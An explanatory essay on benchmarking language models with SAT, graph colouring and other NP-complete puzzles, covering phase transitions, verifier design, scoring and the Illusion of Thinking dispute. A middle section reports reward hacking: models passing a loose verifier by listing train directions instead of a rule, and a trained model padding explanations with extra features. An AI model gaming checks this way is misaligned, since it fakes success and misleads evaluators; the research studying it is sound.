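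Most of the questions were about food, with each variable presented as a dish and each clause as a diner. A diner who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model had to sort the dishes into two lists, to order and not to order, so that every diner was satisfied, or return empty lists if that was impossible. A second version gave the model the bare formula as lists of numbers. The task also had a yes-or-no version.

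GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 all did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region in between. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no difference there. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also did worse in the hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the other four were in the easy regions.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that the four weaker models rely on statistical patterns that stop working near the transition, while R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. Accuracy fell and then recovered as the ratio rose and the formulas got longer, which rules out the simpler explanation that models failed only because of length.

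The recovery at high ratios may not reflect better reasoning, however. Nearly every formula there is impossible, so a model can score well by answering "impossible" whenever the list of diners is long. Hazra and colleagues suspect that models do this, and in one of their examples a model's response calls a formula with 49 clauses too complex to solve by hand and gives an empty answer. The left side of the curve, where accuracy falls as solutions become scarcer, is better evidence about reasoning.

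On satisfiable formulas in both the easy and hard regions, the four models' accuracy rose with the satisfiability ratio, the share of all assignments that are solutions. Pattern matching could explain this, but so could following a sensible method carelessly, since a mistake matters less when many answers are right. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions, which is harder to explain by luck.

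R1's written reasoning supports the more favourable reading. R1 looked for pure literals, chose variables that appeared often, followed the consequences of each choice, and backed up when it reached a contradiction. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. But R1 often gave up before finishing its search, and it made clerical mistakes, such as checking 47 of 48 clauses or treating a variable as still set after undoing the choice that set it. Its searches were less orderly on the menu questions than on bare formulas. In the yes-or-no version, it was good at recognising that a formula had a solution, though it often couldn't find one when asked for one.

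Unlike MiniSAT's running time, which falls again at high ratios, R1's reasoning kept getting longer as the ratio rose, even where the formulas were easy. When its first attempt failed, R1 tried several other strategies before concluding that there was no solution. The length of its reasoning seems to have depended on the length of the formula at least as much as on the formula's difficulty.

R1 could also use up to 32,000 tokens for its reasoning, while the other models had limits of 8,000 to 16,000 for their whole output. The limits probably don't explain the gap, because the other models wrote about the same amount however long the question was. Hazra and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning caused it, since R1 was built on DeepSeek V3 and did far better than V3.

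2-SAT, one of the easier problem families tested, has two literals in each clause. A clause "A or B" can therefore be read as "if not A, then B". Following chains of these implications solves any formula quickly, so 2-SAT is in P. It also has a phase transition, at a ratio of 1. The four weaker models' accuracy dipped there too, so a dip near a transition can't show that a model has run into the difficulty of NP-complete problems.

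Horn-SAT, also in P, allows at most one unnegated variable in each clause, so its clauses work like rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A solver can start with every variable false and make one true only when a rule forces it to. The four models showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT. R1 was nearly perfect on both 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, but more balanced questions would make that result stronger, because only about 16% of the formulas in each collection have a solution. On a test with the same mix, answering "impossible" every time would score about 84%.

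These formulas are so small that a program can try every assignment in an instant, since ten variables allow only 1,024. A model that writes out its work has less room. Even R1's limit of 32,000 tokens allows only about 31 per assignment, too few to check 40-odd clauses, so it needed some way of narrowing the search. But results at this size can't show how a model performs when the number of assignments is astronomical. Hazra and colleagues point out that conventional solvers handle thousands of variables. When they had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menus into formulas for MiniSAT to solve, it scored close to 100% at every ratio.

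Small size also blurs the transition, because the ratio of 4.267 applies to very large formulas. With three variables, a formula is impossible to satisfy only if all eight combinations of signs appear among its clauses. With 13 clauses, a ratio of 4.3, this happens about 14% of the time. The chance reaches one half at about 20 clauses, a ratio of more than 6. Pooling formulas with three to ten variables therefore mixes several different transitions. A test with 50 or 100 variables would locate the hard region much more precisely.

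## Checking answers and computing scores

To check a model's answer to a vertex cover question, NPPC's verifier takes the last block of JSON in the response. It then checks that the list of nodes isn't empty, that every number in it refers to a node in the graph, that the list is no longer than the question allows, and that every edge has at least one endpoint in the list. There is no partial credit, so a list that misses one edge in a hundred counts as wrong.

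A verifier that omits a check can accept wrong answers. Yang and colleagues publish a list of the errors that their verifiers report. The only error specific to three-colouring is that two neighbouring nodes have the same colour, and the list has no entry for using a fourth colour. A general check on the format of answers may catch that. If it doesn't, an answer that gives every node its own colour would pass.

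Verifiers can also mark a response wrong because it contains no answer. On 3-SAT, most of the reasoning model QwQ-32B's errors were due to missing JSON, mainly because the model reached its 7,500-token limit while still reasoning. *NPHardEval* gives a model up to ten tries to produce a readable answer, and reports the share of questions where all ten fail as a separate failure rate.

### Guesses, witnesses and optimal values

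On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin scores 50% on average. If one answer is more common, always giving that answer scores higher, as with the Horn-SAT formulas, most of which were impossible to satisfy. One correction is to subtract the chance score from the model's score, then divide by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score. A model that scores 75% on a balanced set then gets (75 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 50%.

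A witness is usually much harder to guess. In the eight-node graph used earlier to illustrate vertex cover, one of the 56 possible sets of three nodes is a cover, so a random pick succeeds 1.8% of the time. In the five-node graph with three colours, six of the 243 possible colourings are valid, or 2.5%.

Asking for a witness doesn't guarantee a low chance score. In NPPC's betweenness problem, elements must be ordered so that the middle element of each listed triple lies somewhere between the other two. At level 1 there are three elements and one triple, and two of the six orders work. In the level-1 bandwidth problem, every order works. A tester can find the chance score for any level by running the verifier on random answers in the right format, which takes very little compute.

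A third kind of question asks for an optimal value, such as the smallest number of single-letter edits that turn "cef" into "ccb". Checking the response requires the correct value, which is 2 here, so the tester needs a reference solver or an instance built around a known optimum. Edit distance is in P and the solver is quick, but a solver for an NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip, may take far too long.

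A bare number is also easy to guess. Two three-letter strings are never more than three edits apart, which leaves four possible answers. Two small models tested in *NPHardEval*, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, appear to have guessed in this way. They scored almost nothing on edit distance without worked examples. Given five examples of the same difficulty as the question, they scored 0.32 and 0.29, close to the 0.32 that the much stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo scored without any. When the examples were five levels harder than the question, both models still answered in the right format, but their scores fell to 0.015 and zero. A model that had learned to count edits should also have scored well with harder examples. More likely, both models wrote numbers similar to those in the examples, and these were often right when the examples resembled the question.

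### Weighted accuracy and the drop at NP-hard

*NPHardEval* combines a model's results on the ten levels of a task into a weighted accuracy, in which level 10 counts ten times as much as level 1. If A₁ is the share of correct answers at level 1, and so on, the formula is

(1 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ + … + 10 × A₁₀) / 55

where 55 is the sum of the weights. A model that is perfect on levels 1 to 5 and fails everything above gets 15/55, or 0.27, although it answered half the questions correctly. So does a model that solves only levels 5 and 10, or one that gets 27% at every level. On a yes-or-no task, a model that solves levels 1 to 5 and tosses a coin on the rest would average 35/55, or 0.64. Guessing more than doubles its score because the questions it can't answer carry most of the weight. *NPHardEval* acknowledges that the linear weights are a simple rule of thumb.

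The 12 models tested in 2023 had an average weighted accuracy of 0.24 on the tasks in P, 0.25 on the NP-complete tasks and 0.02 on the NP-hard tasks. *NPHardEval* presents the drop to 0.02 as a decline in performance as problems become more complex. However, the answer format also changes at that point, because two of the three NP-complete tasks ask for true or false and none of the NP-hard tasks do.

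Colouring and route planning appear in both classes, which allows a direct comparison. The scores below are for four models on the standard ten levels.

| Model | Route: true or false | Route: find the shortest | Colouring: true or false | Colouring: give the colours | Knapsack: find the best load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.733 | 0.076 | 0.187 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.416 | 0.013 | 0.560 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
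| Mistral-7b | 0.627 | 0.000 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Phi-2 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.120 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

Mistral-7b has the best score on true-or-false routes, 0.627 against GPT-4 Turbo's 0.140, yet it never found a shortest route. Each task has 100 questions, so with these weights, random guessing on a balanced set would score between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time. Mistral-7b's routes score is only just above that range, and its true-or-false colouring score and both of Qwen-14b's true-or-false scores are within it. GPT-4 Turbo's routes score is far worse than guessing on a balanced set, so either the set was unbalanced or many of its replies were unusable.

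*NPHardEval* classes the knapsack problem as NP-complete but asks for the best load. If complexity class determined the scores, models should score about as well on knapsack as on the other two NP-complete tasks, but three of the four models scored zero on it.

Moving to the NP-hard version of the colouring task may not have made the problem harder. The sample prompt for that version does not require the fewest colours, and it allows four on a graph that needs only two. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.733 to 0.076, probably more because it had to write out a colour for every node, where one mistake makes the whole answer wrong and a guess is unlikely to be right.

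Random guessing would show much the same drop from the NP-complete class to the NP-hard class as the 12 models. It would average 0.5 on the two true-or-false tasks and nearly zero on knapsack. That gives about 0.33 for the NP-complete class, which is higher than the models' 0.25, and the score on the NP-hard tasks would be close to zero. Some of the models' drop surely reflects difficulty, since finding the shortest route takes more work than recognising that a generous limit is achievable. But the class averages can't separate that from the change of format, so they are poor evidence that models find NP-hard problems harder because they are NP-hard.

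### How precise the scores are

Yang and colleagues test each model on 90 instances per level of each problem, 30 from each of three random seeds. If the model's true success rate is 50%, chance alone will move the measured rate by up to about 10 percentage points either way in 95% of tests. At a true rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 points.

Yang and colleagues mainly summarize scores with the interquartile mean, which is the average after discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This keeps a few outliers from moving the average. Suppose a model's scores at eight levels are 100, 100, 90, 70, 40, 10, 0 and 0. The middle four average 52.5. If a better model scores 10 instead of 0 at the last two levels, the interquartile mean is still 52.5, because the two lowest scores are discarded either way. When they pool all the levels, the measure therefore barely reflects the first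 successes on the hardest questions, which a benchmark with rising difficulty is supposed to detect. They also report the ordinary mean, which in this example rises from 51.25 to 53.75.

Each level of a problem has only three scores, one per seed. A quarter of three is less than one, so the interquartile mean discards no scores and equals the ordinary mean.

The published error ranges have a related weakness. Yang and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the observed scores at random, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies. With three scores, one sample in 27 (3.7%) contains only the lowest score. A 95% range leaves off just 2.5% at the bottom, so it runs from the worst seed's score to the best seed's. The published numbers fit this. For example, on 3-SAT at level 2, DeepSeek-R1-32B has a score of 0.52 and a range of 0.40 to 0.70, which is what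 12, 14 and 21 correct answers out of 30 would give.

Such ranges are often too narrow. Where a model solved none of the 90 instances, the published range is 0.00 to 0.00, although a model with a true success rate of 3% would get that result about once in 15 tests. At level 4 of 3-SAT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.54, with a range of 0.50 to 0.60, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.68, with a range of 0.60 to 0.80. With 90 questions each, a difference of 14 points is about the most that chance would produce between two equally good models, so the gap is less solid than it looks from ranges that only just touch. If both models had the same questions, as the shared seeds suggest, comparing them question by question could test the difference more precisely.

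### Credit for near misses

A benchmark can give partial credit for answers close to the optimum instead of marking each one right or wrong. If the smallest cover has 20 nodes, a cover of 25 might score 20/25, or 80%. This gets more information from each question, but it can give very crude methods too much credit. At NPPC's levels 5 to 10, the planted cover has half the graph's nodes. If no smaller cover exists, an answer that lists every node would score 50%.

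A slightly more careful method takes any uncovered edge, adds both its ends, and repeats. The resulting cover is at most twice the minimum size, because every cover must include at least one end of each edge chosen. In the eight-node graph, choosing 1–3, 2–4 and 5–6 gives a cover of six nodes, when three are enough.

No known fast algorithm guarantees a much better ratio on every graph. The Unique Games Conjecture explains why, and OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026, with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming. For vertex cover, it implies that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard. Colouring is even harder to approximate. A few weeks before OpenAI's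 release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published a related proof. It implies that even if a graph can be coloured with three colours, finding a colouring that uses any fixed number of extra colours is still NP-hard, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

These are worst-case results, so they don't limit what a model can achieve on a benchmark's graphs. A short program can find the smallest cover of a 40-node graph exactly. A model that averages 95% of the optimum has therefore not exceeded any theoretical limit, and the natural comparison is with a simple method's score on the same instances.

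### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Even a verifier with no bugs can reward the wrong thing if it checks only a stand-in for what the tester wants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in a set of 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives some trains, their cars, and each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find the simplest rule that explains the directions and write it as a short logic program. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

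Many differently worded rules can be equally correct, so comparing the answer with a reference solution would be unfair. The usual verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it gives the correct directions. But "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes, even though it contains no rule and could not predict the direction of a third train.

Some of the models did this. GPT-5 Mini answered one puzzle by stating, train by train, that trains 0 to 9 go east. GPT-5 was less obvious, giving a rule that a train goes east if it has any car from a list of particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the shortcut. The form of the answer seems weak evidence for that, since the task demanded a rule and joining named cars with "or" is the easiest way to make a list look like one.

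A second check detects the shortcut by testing the model's answer on the same puzzle with every train and car renamed. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule "has a red car" still gives the right directions, but a list that mentions train 0 no longer matches anything. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning the developer keeps hidden.

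The table covers the 250 puzzles in the hardest of four tiers. Its last column is the sum of the first two columns, which is what the original verifier would have reported.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only by shortcut | Score without the renaming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
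| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5 Nano would have ranked first, GPT-5 Mini at high effort second, and GPT-5 third. With the test, the order of these three is reversed. A loose verifier can evidently change how models rank as well as raise their scores.

Across the 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Nano took the shortcut 368 times; GPT-5 Mini, 83 times at high effort and 32 at medium; OLMo-3.1 32B, 13 times; and GPT-5, four times. Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never took it. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with such rewards take the shortcut.

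The comparison supports a link but has some gaps. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, so the classification of its models is an assumption. Two open models that did have this training, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1's 13 shortcuts are suggestive because its developers used the same set-up as for OLMo-3 32B but trained for longer, though 13 in 1,000 is not many.

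Shortcuts became much more common as the puzzles got harder. Helff and colleagues count 40 in the first ten difficulty levels and 458 in the last ten. GPT-5 Nano accounts for most of the shortcuts in both ranges, but the other models show the same trend. Models seem to mostly fall back on a list when they can't find a rule.

More computing time also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini took none at low effort and more at each higher setting. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go into exploiting the verifier rather than into better reasoning, but in their own results on the hardest tier, solutions that used a real rule increased more than shortcuts did. Going from low to high effort raised the share of puzzles solved with a real rule from 8% to 44%, while shortcuts rose from 0% to 24%.

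The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in the reward, which came from the original check in the first run and from the check with renamed objects in the second. In the first run, the rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the original check kept rising while the reward under renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared in the second run.

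This shows that a model can learn the shortcut from a loose verifier, and that tightening the verifier can prevent it. The experiment used one fairly small model and one kind of puzzle, with one run for each verifier, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Leaky tests and padded reasons

A loose verifier doesn't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison on short programming tasks, where the verifier runs the model's program on a few test cases, so some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set with about 105 per task, and did five training runs of 400 steps with each set.

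The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward despite failing the larger set, and found that 48% were wrong and the others failed because of quirks in the tests. Yet the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was as high at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong answers. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

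One possible reason for the difference is that listing the trains works on every puzzle, so a model can learn it once and use it everywhere. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were ordinary mistakes that each happened to pass the tests for a particular task, and there was no general trick to learn. Longer training or larger models might still lead to a different result. Although training on the original tests did little harm, a score based on them would be too high. Zhang also cites an audit of two widely used sets of programming tasks, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

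Verifiers that judge explanations have a different weakness. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's level of authorisation. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision and score the explanation accordingly.

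They then trained the model with cruder verifiers while tracking this exact score. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, which satisfies that check. In one case it cited eight features where three would have been enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.87, averaged over two runs.

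Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision, "allow" or "block". Given two explanations of different quality, it scored the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, so it was no better than chance at judging explanations. During training, nearly every answer soon received full marks, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

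### What an exact witness check catches

A complete check of a colouring goes through every edge and counts the colours. It covers everything the question asks for, which a handful of test cases does not, so no wrong colouring can pass if the code is right. In vertex cover questions, the size limit matters because without it a model could solve any of them by listing all the nodes, much as Arunkumar and colleagues' model cited nearly all the features. Guesses also rarely pass, except on instances that are very small or have a great many solutions.

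Listing labels is harder to rule out. In the train puzzles, the shortcut was to answer for the trains given instead of finding a rule that covers others. A colouring question asks only about the graph given, so a correct colouring of that graph is a complete and legitimate answer. But the benchmark's builders want to know whether the model has a method that works on other graphs. They have to infer this from many answers, because a single colouring can't show it, and the inference is only as reliable as the choice of instances. The check also ignores the reasoning, so a model that finds a planted clique by picking the nodes with the most edges gets the same mark as one that searches for it.

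The renaming test needs a change here, because a correct colouring names particular nodes and would always fail if the tester renamed them afterwards. The tester has to rename the nodes and shuffle the edges before asking, give the model both versions of the question, and compare the results over many graphs. A model that relies on the generator always writing the planted node first, for example, would do much worse on the shuffled versions. But a model that uses the number of edges at each node to pick out planted cliques would do just as well as before, because renaming doesn't change those numbers.

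## What falling accuracy on larger problems shows

Language models in late 2026 still lose accuracy as problems grow. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests them on real-world graphs given in very long prompts. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three of Google's Gemini models scored between 69% and 88% when the relevant connected part of the graph had size 100, but between 43% and 67% when it had size 250. GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models stayed between 36% and 54%, below the other four models at every size.

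In another task, the model must decide whether a path leads from one node to another. A program can solve this by searching outwards from the first node, much as in two-colouring, so the problem is in P. Accuracy still fell as the questions got deeper. From a depth of 16, both GPT-5.6 models and the Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, which is no better than guessing.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite habit, with models tending to call every formula satisfiable. They often scored well this way, although their performance dropped sharply as the number of variables grew. Changes in accuracy on yes-or-no problems can therefore depend on how the share of problems whose correct answer is yes changes with size.

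The problem size at which accuracy drops changes from one generation of models to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) plots accuracy against size for 200 logic problems. Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect even on the longest problems. Gemini 3 declined much faster, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 all ended below 40%. Most of the remaining models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, already did poorly on very small problems, so their poor results can't be due to size.

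### The curves from 2024 and 2025

Yang and colleagues ran NPPC on ten models from 2024 and early 2025, without tools. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on all twelve core problems they tested. On 3-SAT, most of the models they accessed online fell from at least 80% at the lowest difficulty to nearly zero at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 declined most slowly but still finished at 15% or less. At level 10, most scores were around or below 10%, as Yang and colleagues had intended when they calibrated the levels.

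The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success on the shortest common superstring problem, where every other model fell below 20% at level 10. All ten models did about equally well on the bandwidth problem. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because the problem was unfamiliar to all of them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini ranked first most often, but the ranking changed from problem to problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run here as a non-reasoning model, did better overall than the reasoning model o1-mini.

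Yang and colleagues also counted the tokens each model used. On 3-SAT, DeepSeek-R1 typically used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on a formula it solved, and some responses from OpenAI's o-series passed 40,000, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed under 2,000. As problems got harder, the stronger models used more tokens at first and then fewer.

BeyondBench covers far more models (101), but its headline comparison between suites is weak evidence about the effect of problem size. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 93% on the easy suite and 59% on the hard one. The easy suite consists of tasks such as adding and counting, so the two scores compare different problems, not small and large versions of the same problem. Models that score over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, get only about 50% on BeyondBench's generated tasks, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that older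 benchmarks overstate reasoning. But generated tasks such as Sudoku are not new versions of the GSM8K problems, so the difference can't show how much of the GSM8K score came from memory.

GPT-5 scored highest on the hard suite, at 72%, but it had access to tools. Without them, its overall score falls by about 17 points to roughly 67%, below GPT-OSS-120B's 76%. Apart from the GPT-5 models, o3 did best on the hard suite, with 62%.

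The results for individual tasks are more useful, because they do vary the size.

| Task | Smaller instances | Larger instances |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80–90% on 4×4 grids | Below 10% on 9×9 grids |
| Tower of Hanoi, most open models | Good results with 3 to 5 disks | Complete failure from 6 disks |
| Order for multiplying matrices | Good results up to 7 to 10 matrices | Close to zero |
| Graph colouring, GPT-OSS | 100% with 12 nodes | 77% with 40 nodes |
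| Letter-for-digit sums, GPT-OSS | 78% with short words | 90% with longer words |

These curves don't follow complexity classes, although Srivastava and colleagues describe a steep decline as complexity goes from polynomial to exponential. Accuracy collapses on the matrix problem, which is in P, but falls only gently on graph colouring, which is NP-complete in general.

Accuracy on letter-for-digit sums, such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, rises as the problems get larger. Each letter stands for a different digit, so an ordinary puzzle has at most ten letters and about 3.6 million possible assignments, however long the words are. Longer words add columns to the sum, and each column rules out more assignments. Srivastava and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that models can use the extra structure.

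### What else changes with size

Larger instances may need more search, but they also differ from smaller ones in several other ways that can lower a score. For example, NPPC's 3-SAT formulas get longer but never need much search.

Larger problems also have longer prompts, which can lower accuracy. At level 10 of the superstring problem, prompts exceed 50,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead to its handling of long texts. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of text length from that of reasoning difficulty. Its generator varies the core clauses, which determine whether a formula has a solution, separately from the other clauses. If accuracy falls when only the other clauses increase, the cause is the amount of text rather than a longer chain of deductions.

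Longer problems also produce longer answers, which may hit the output limit or come out in the wrong format. QwQ-32B's answers often hit the limit on 3-SAT, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini broke the required format more often as the difficulty level rose. Yang and colleagues compare the format errors to a person forgetting the instructions after working on a hard problem for a long time.

A model may also make bookkeeping errors, such as choosing the right move but writing down the wrong position after it, or losing track of one clause among many. *LEAD* (2026) separates these from errors in following a strategy by giving models the optimal strategy for a puzzle and asking for every move and the resulting position. A wrong move then suggests that the model failed to follow the strategy, while a wrong position after a correct move suggests that it failed to track the position. In another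 condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move at a time, so it has no long history to manage.

Some models also give up. On a vertex cover question with 40 nodes, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that checking which edges had no other cover would be too time-consuming, then guessed that most nodes had several edges. On another problem, it proposed a 20-letter string while noting that some required pieces might be missing. This could explain why token use falls at the highest levels, and it lowers the score without showing whether the model could have finished the work.

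### Small errors over many steps

Even a very reliable model will probably fail if the task is long enough. Suppose it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step task is 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

This effect is easy to see in the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one more. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution at three levels of reliability.

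| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 73% with five disks (31 moves) to 8% with eight (255 moves). Each move is equally reliable at both sizes, but a graph of accuracy against the number of disks would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

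If a model becomes more reliable, its accuracy drops at a larger problem size, but how much larger depends on the puzzle. Making errors ten times rarer lets a model complete about ten times as many moves at the same success rate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives how solution length grows with puzzle size in several puzzles used in these tests. In the Tower of Hanoi, ten times as many moves means only three or four more disks.

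In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so the same improvement allows about three times as many pieces. In Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the number of moves is proportional to the number of blocks, so the improvement allows about ten times as many blocks.

All-or-nothing marking can hide such gains entirely. With seven disks, Srivastava and colleagues found that ordinary models went wrong around move 23 of 127 and reasoning models around move 89. The reasoning models' attempts still scored zero, although they got almost four times as far.

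Real errors needn't be independent, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. The calculation is a baseline for comparison with an accuracy curve. A drop much steeper than the baseline would suggest that individual steps get harder as the problem grows, or that the model has changed its approach.

### What theory says about the limits

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. Each layer can combine information from the whole prompt at once. This design suits work that can proceed in parallel, such as adding up many numbers, better than work in which each step depends on the last.

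A model might be given a long list of directions, such as "from 17 go to 4" and "from 4 go to 31", and have to find where someone who starts at 17 is after n moves. The obvious method takes n steps in sequence, and the known shortcuts also need more rounds as n grows. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a standard model of a transformer that answers immediately can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size. If such circuits can't solve everything in P, as most complexity theorists believe, then some problems in P are beyond every transformer of this kind once the input is large enough.

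Writing intermediate steps removes that restriction. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a response of 10,000 tokens allows 10,000 passes through the layers, one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Their result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them.

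The limit on answering without written reasoning also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it does not rule out strong results at ordinary sizes. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks without writing out any reasoning.

NP-complete problems add a limit that applies to every kind of solver. Suppose some solver always finished within a polynomial number of steps and coloured every three-colourable graph correctly. Since three-colouring is NP-complete, P would then equal NP. So if P differs from NP, every solver with a polynomial budget must fail on some graphs, whether it is a language model, a person or a program such as MiniSAT. It must in fact fail on infinitely many, because a table of answers could patch a finite number of failures. (Models usually make random choices as they write, and for solvers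 that do, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomness doesn't help.)

A fixed cap on output is even stricter. A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out a list of 100,000 numbers, although copying a list takes no reasoning.

Failure at some enormous size is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, since every solver with a limited budget eventually fails. But the theorem doesn't imply that failures start at 40 nodes, or that they include graphs a generator is likely to produce. A difference between P and NP doesn't explain why a model fails on a small instance with most of its budget left.

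The problem size at which accuracy drops is more informative than the fact that it drops, provided the models attempt the same instances under the same limits. In NPPC, o3-mini did better than o1-mini, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 later improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro at logic proofs. This shows that newer models can handle longer problems of that kind, but not whether they do so through better search, better bookkeeping or more practice on similar questions.

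### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a much stronger conclusion from curves like these in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, took 25 samples at each puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator.

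Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Reasoning models wrote less as puzzles neared that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. When they put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

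Critics quickly found a serious fault in River Crossing. The original test kept using a three-person boat as the number of pairs rose past five, but the puzzle has no solution with that boat and six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025) was among those who pointed this out, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and called it full of errors, but its objection about the boat is correct.

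Lawsen's argument about output limits held up less well. An earlier version assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at about seven disks, close to where accuracy was reported to collapse. Readers objected that models don't do this. The corrected version assumes a single final list with ten tokens per move, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. Most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit.

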